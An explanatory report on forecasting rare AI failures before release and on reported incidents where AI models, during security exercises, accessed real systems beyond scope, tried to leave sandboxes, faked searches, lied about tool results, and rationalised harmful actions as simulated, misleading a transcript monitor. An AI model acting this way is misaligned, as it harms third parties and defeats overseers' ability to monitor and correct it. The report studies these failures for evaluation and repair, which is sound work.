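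Williams and colleagues corrected two errors in this comparison. They had entered the previous rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was. The other error was in the forecasts from provocative prompts. After they fixed it, the simulation was closer than those forecasts in 6 of 9 categories instead of 8, and they caution that this advantage no longer counts as a confirmed prediction.

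The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000, but it rose to 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so that any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. They estimate that no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5 if the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly.

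A state includes the tools a system can use and what they return, so the same conversation with different tools is a different state. This problem is worse for agents, whose work may depend on hundreds of tool results. Letting an unreleased agent act on real systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used a coding agent. At first, a model that had to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original session, the code files, a database of past tool results and read-only network services.

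The new model also writes only one reply in a conversation that the old model conducted. If GPT-5.4 tends to lead conversations somewhere that GPT-5.2 never did, the simulation misses those states. DAgger addresses the same problem in training. Early experiments with longer simulations did not improve the forecasts much, but they may help more for agents that work alone for hours.

### How rare is too rare?

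Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT replies after its release. Their audit found no new kind, and they assumed it would notice any that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 0.00286% would appear about 20 times on average in such a sample, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times.

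In a billion replies, a behaviour just below this threshold would still occur almost 29,000 times. The assumption about the audit also has little support so far. The main evidence is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

Measuring a behaviour that developers already know about takes fewer cases than discovering a new one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest measurable rate at about one in 200,000 messages. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and recommends simulating deployment as a supplement to adversarial testing.

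As with any random sample, these thresholds allow much higher failure rates within rare states. If 0.1% of conversations concern a crisis, a new kind of failure that occurs only in those conversations would have to affect about 2.9% of them to reach the 0.00286% threshold.

### Tests with public conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 public conversations from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the researchers used the public conversations to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.

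*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the old conversations at about the rate seen in real use, even though the conversations predate the behaviour. But the errors were about 37 times as large for six categories related to agents and tools, such as lying about tool results. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few of the states in which these failures occur. A failure also needs a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 conversations.

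Sheahan and Carroll then had an AI judge check how models from four companies replied to 10,000 of these prompts, looking for any misbehaviour. They compared the resulting ranking of the models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.97 for the 11 models that appeared in both.

If ordinary conversations rank models in the same order as a test of extreme situations, the same tendencies may be shaping behaviour in both. If so, common states would provide evidence about rare ones. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a less encouraging explanation, that common faults such as made-up facts and poor judgement about when to refuse may largely determine Petri's overall score as well. An evaluator could tell these explanations apart by removing the common faults from Petri's score and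 checking whether the rankings still agree. Until somebody does this, a good result on ordinary conversations is weak evidence that a model is safe in extreme ones.

### Using ordinary and provocative inputs together

A random sample of ordinary inputs shows how often failures occur, including failures nobody thought to look for, as long as they are common enough to appear in the sample. Inputs designed to provoke failures can reveal ones that a random sample would almost never contain, but not how often they occur. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and can miss important ones by testing the wrong inputs.

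Developers who already know about a rare state can oversample typical cases of it and reweight the results, as in the earlier review of rare requests. If 0.1% of conversations concern a crisis and the chatbot fails in 1% of those, developers who replay 5,000 crisis conversations can estimate the overall failure rate with a standard error of about 14% of that rate, compared with about 38% for a random sample of 700,000 conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of targeted sampling as a next step for Deployment Simulation.

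The two kinds of input are also useful for checking different things about a repair. After training a model on a correction from a crisis conversation, a developer needs to test it on crisis conversations, including hard ones, to find out whether the failure has gone. A random sample is better for finding side effects, because replaying hundreds of thousands of conversations could reveal damage that nobody thought to test for.

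## What should an evaluator conclude from a real incident?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered that versions of its Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, which involved four models and seven runs. One run was of Claude Mythos 5, one was of an unreleased research model, and four were of Claude Opus 4.7 and all reached the same company. Anthropic found the fourth incident later, in a run of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and has studied it less closely.

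### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. The company later realised it had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests unrelated to security. A first stage picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

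The failure rate in the situation that mattered is higher than four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. About 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and a model that can't reach the internet can't fail in this way. Probably few of the rest combined an instruction to attack something, a false statement that the internet was out of reach, and no workable way to finish the task within its scope. The failure rate depends on how many transcripts fit that description, which the total of 481 million doesn't show. The seven affected runs would imply a rate of 0.1% if 7,000 transcripts fit, and 10% if only 70 did.

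The choice of denominator matters a great deal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic also simulated the incidents to see how often its models would cause severe harm.

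| Cases counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Incidents among all transcripts searched | 1 in 120 million |
| Affected runs in the July review (6 of 141,006) | 1 in 23,500 |
| Mythos 5 runs in AISI's test with out-of-scope actions (9 of 43) | 21% |
| Mythos 5 runs in the simulation with a severely harmful action | 82% |

None of these is the rate for ordinary use. The first two pool several models and many kinds of task, AISI deliberately gave the model internet access in its test, and the simulation used an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour.

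The large search is better evidence that Anthropic has not overlooked many similar incidents, but this depends on how reliably it detects them. It found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still have about a 5% chance of catching all four.

### From an operational failure to two faults

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." (A harness is the software that runs a test.) The prompt had misinformed the models, so they had a false but arguably reasonable belief. The research model had also stopped once it recognised that its target was real. If this explanation were right, the fault would be confined to misconfigured tests, and Anthropic could fix it by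 sealing the network and correcting the prompt.

By September, Anthropic had concluded that two faults recurred across the incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Either could affect any long task in which a model meets an obstacle. The company also said its claims about the models' beliefs had been too strong, given that they were based only on what the models said they believed.

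Mythos 5 judged the evidence differently when it saw it in isolation. Researchers gave fresh copies of the model each tool output from the original run, without the preceding transcript, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. For the research model, while it was investigating whether its environment was real, the figures were 66% and 31%.

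The models could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the context made them discount it. The context included the false statement that there was no internet access, which would lead even an unbiased reader to discount the evidence somewhat. Suppose that statement puts a reader's odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of everything being simulated. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would bring the odds to about even. The Mythos 5 run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so the evidence should have accumulated, although observations of the same network are far from independent. We can't tell from this test alone how much of the gap was bias.

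### Changing the evidence

Resampling tests the July explanation more directly. Researchers return to a point in the transcript, edit what the model has seen, and let it continue many times. If a false belief caused the harmful action, adding evidence against that belief should make the action less common.

Just before Mythos 5 committed to its harmful plan, researchers added signs that the systems were real. The share of continuations in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model stopped pursuing the original plan only when a message stated outright that it was dealing with the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out a similar plan in 22% of continuations.

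This is strong evidence against the July explanation, but the added signs may not have made Mythos 5 much more convinced that it could do harm. When researchers asked whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged that they might in 10% of continuations without the signs and 17% with them, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. The signs may only have made it mention the possibility more often.

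Similar edits to the Opus 4.7 transcript gave a different result.

| Added to the Opus 4.7 transcript | Continuations that engaged the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established real business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, but assumed that it had permission. Evidence about permission therefore made a difference, but more evidence that the company was real did not. Most of the remaining 23% only read information. Responding to both incidents by teaching models to recognise the real internet would have done little for Opus 4.7.

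The edits also undermined a hopeful detail in Anthropic's July account, that the research model, its most recent, had stopped by itself. When researchers reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If the chances are strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth, but a single good outcome was clearly poor evidence that the model was safe.

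Corrections also worked better when they were more recent. Researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The same pattern appeared in the other two incidents that Anthropic studied closely. An evaluator who corrects a model and sees it comply should therefore check whether it still complies several turns later.

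All these experiments continue transcripts in which a model was already on a bad course, and AI graders classified most of the results. Comparisons between edited versions are more reliable than the absolute rates, because a grader's errors affect both versions.

### Other models and other kinds of task

To find out how far the faults extended, Anthropic ran its models through simulated scenarios from the start. One recreated an exercise that could only be solved by going outside its scope. Another consisted of ordinary software, data and infrastructure tasks that a model couldn't complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in.

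| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Every model sometimes took a severely harmful action in the security exercise, so the problem isn't unique to Mythos 5. Models are also willing to cross boundaries outside security work. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to do so according to Anthropic's own figures.

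If a single fault caused both behaviors, the two rates would tend to rise and fall together, but their correlation across these eight models is only about 0.2. Eight models are too few to settle the matter, though Mythos 5.1 stands out because it never tried to leave its sandbox and still caused severe harm in a third of the security runs. Recklessness may be several faults, and later training may have fixed only some of them.

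A third scenario was modelled on an incident in which OpenAI's models reached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack in this scenario, but a version of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs after Anthropic deliberately trained it in environments that encourage reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). This shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not that it caused the real incidents.

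The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so some of those runs may reveal a flaw in the simulation rather than in the model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or better recognition of tests. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports a further improvement in controlled tests in November, but this doesn't settle the disagreement.

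### Searching the training data

Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, so it could not fix the problem by removing one faulty training environment and retraining. Mild forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in about 2 to 4% of training episodes across five models. They did not become more common as training went on, and for Mythos 5 the rate fell from 3.4% to 2.0%, so reinforcement learning didn't seem to be rewarding them directly.

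Behavior that more closely matched the incident was rarer. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive actions by saying that the environment was simulated. Most of these episodes were computer-use tasks, some of which had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the environments were simulated, but it may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

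The search also found a decision that probably made things worse. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish, and another without them. It released the second because employees found it more usable and the safety tests showed only a small difference. It now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a midway checkpoint with a wider set of these tasks. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1.

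This experiment is better evidence than the search of past episodes about how to repair the fault, because it changed the training and measured the effect. But biased reasoning can't be the whole explanation for the incidents. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all scored worse on it on average than Mythos 5, yet caused severe harm in the security exercise less than half as often. Something else must have made Mythos 5 more willing to act on its rationalisations, and an evaluator who tracked only biased reasoning could declare the repair complete too early.

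### Would it happen in ordinary use?

Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The tests also ran without the safeguards that protect released models. When the company ran a released model's security classifiers on the three main transcripts, it found that they would have blocked all three. The company also says the models pursued only the task they had been given, did not hide evidence and did not coordinate with other agents. Earlier models had shown milder forms of both faults, so the company sees the incidents as more severe cases of a known problem rather than a new kind of misalignment.

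Anthropic had seen both faults before, but this is only partly reassuring. It still had no warning of how severe they could become, because it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its scope. The sandbox results show related behaviour in everyday technical work, where impossible tasks and unclear permissions also seem likely to occur. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use.

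AISI's test also weakens any explanation based on misconfiguration, because internet access in that test was intentional. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the model's behaviour as "severe overreach and dishonesty." That is more serious than what the September assessment reported, which found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four incidents. But AISI's test was also a security exercise without the usual safeguards, so it provides little direct evidence about ordinary use.

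The fault can also affect the safeguards meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Evaluators can reduce this risk by having one reviewer judge the actions without seeing the model's reasoning.

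A company also has an interest in how people interpret its incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's account that Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals in a letter to Congress, then later walked this back. The letter's distinction leaves out the bad reasoning and recklessness that the September assessment identified, which a model can show without having a goal of its own.

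### METR's review

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's broader argument that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August between the company's two accounts of the incidents, treats pervasive and context-dependent misalignment separately, much as an evaluator separates shared faults from local ones. It argues that unknown, severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low. The report raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

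In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agree with the low rating as a best guess. They base this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on their safeguards or alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

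If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, the rating could become outdated with the next model even if the faults become no more common. The incidents fit this concern, since the tests and monitoring both had gaps that only a real failure exposed.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but METR says the company made no redactions and the conclusions did not change during its review. METR is investigating the incidents themselves in a separate project, for which Anthropic agreed to give it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. That should allow a much stronger check than reviewing Anthropic's own account.

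### How much clean testing does a repair need?

Suppose a developer repairs a system after a failure, and an evaluator wants 99% confidence that the failure rate is now below 1 in 1,000. A simple starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before testing. After n clean trials,

probability that the rate is below 0.001 = 1 − 0.999^(n + 1),

which reaches 99% after about 4,600 trials.

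This calculation restarts the count, as if the repaired system were new. If the evaluator doesn't trust the repair at all, the failure still counts. With one failure in n trials,

probability that the rate is below 0.001 = 1 − 0.999^(n + 1) − (n + 1) × 0.001 × 0.999^n,

which reaches 99% after about 6,600 trials in all. A second failure would raise the total to about 8,400.

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software*, show that restarting the count after a failure isn't always the cautious choice. Restarting gives no credit for the clean trials before the failure, but it also discards the failure itself.

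| Trial on which the failure occurred | Further clean trials if the count restarts | Further clean trials if everything counts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,600 | 6,500 |
| 2,000 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 4,000 | 4,600 | 2,600 |

If the system fails early in testing, restarting the trial count after the repair is too lenient for an evaluator who doubts the repair. If it fails late, counting all trials, including those before the repair, is more lenient than restarting, and it gives the repaired system credit for trials that a different version passed. A cautious evaluator can work out how many further trials each method requires and use the larger number.

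Littlewood and Wright also show that how cautious a rule is depends on how the evaluator states the requirement. Suppose the evaluator instead wants the probability of failure on the next trial to be at most 1 in 1,000. With the same prior, that takes 998 clean trials if the count restarts after a failure, and 1,998 trials in all if one failure counts. The first test would have ended after 998 clean trials, so any failure came by trial 998. Counting everything therefore requires at least 1,000 more trials after the failure, so restarting is never the stricter rule under this requirement.

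These numbers assume that the trials are independent and resemble the situations of interest, so confirming a repair in a rare state takes thousands of trials of that state. Repeating a few scenarios isn't a substitute. Anthropic's test for biased reasoning ran 12 scenarios five times each. Passing all 60 runs would give 99% confidence only that a model fails in fewer than about 30% of such scenarios, because repeated runs of the same scenario aren't independent trials. The trials also lose much of their value if the developer trained the system on near-copies of them.

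The result depends heavily on how much the evaluator trusts the repair. If they think there is a 50% chance that it removed the fault completely, and otherwise use the uniform prior, about 90 clean trials are enough for 99% confidence. So few are needed mostly because the uniform prior assumes that any remaining fault would usually cause frequent failures. If a remaining fault would cause failures in just 1% of trials, 90 clean trials would raise the probability that the repair worked only from 50% to about 71%.

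It therefore helps to test a repair where the unrepaired system fails often. In Anthropic's simulated security exercise, a model with Mythos 5's failure rate of 82% would have less than a 1% chance of passing three runs in a row. A few clean runs would be good evidence that a repair had changed the behaviour in that exercise, though it would still take thousands to show that failures had become rare. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still fail the exercise about a third of the time, so neither is ready for a test that requires thousands of clean runs.
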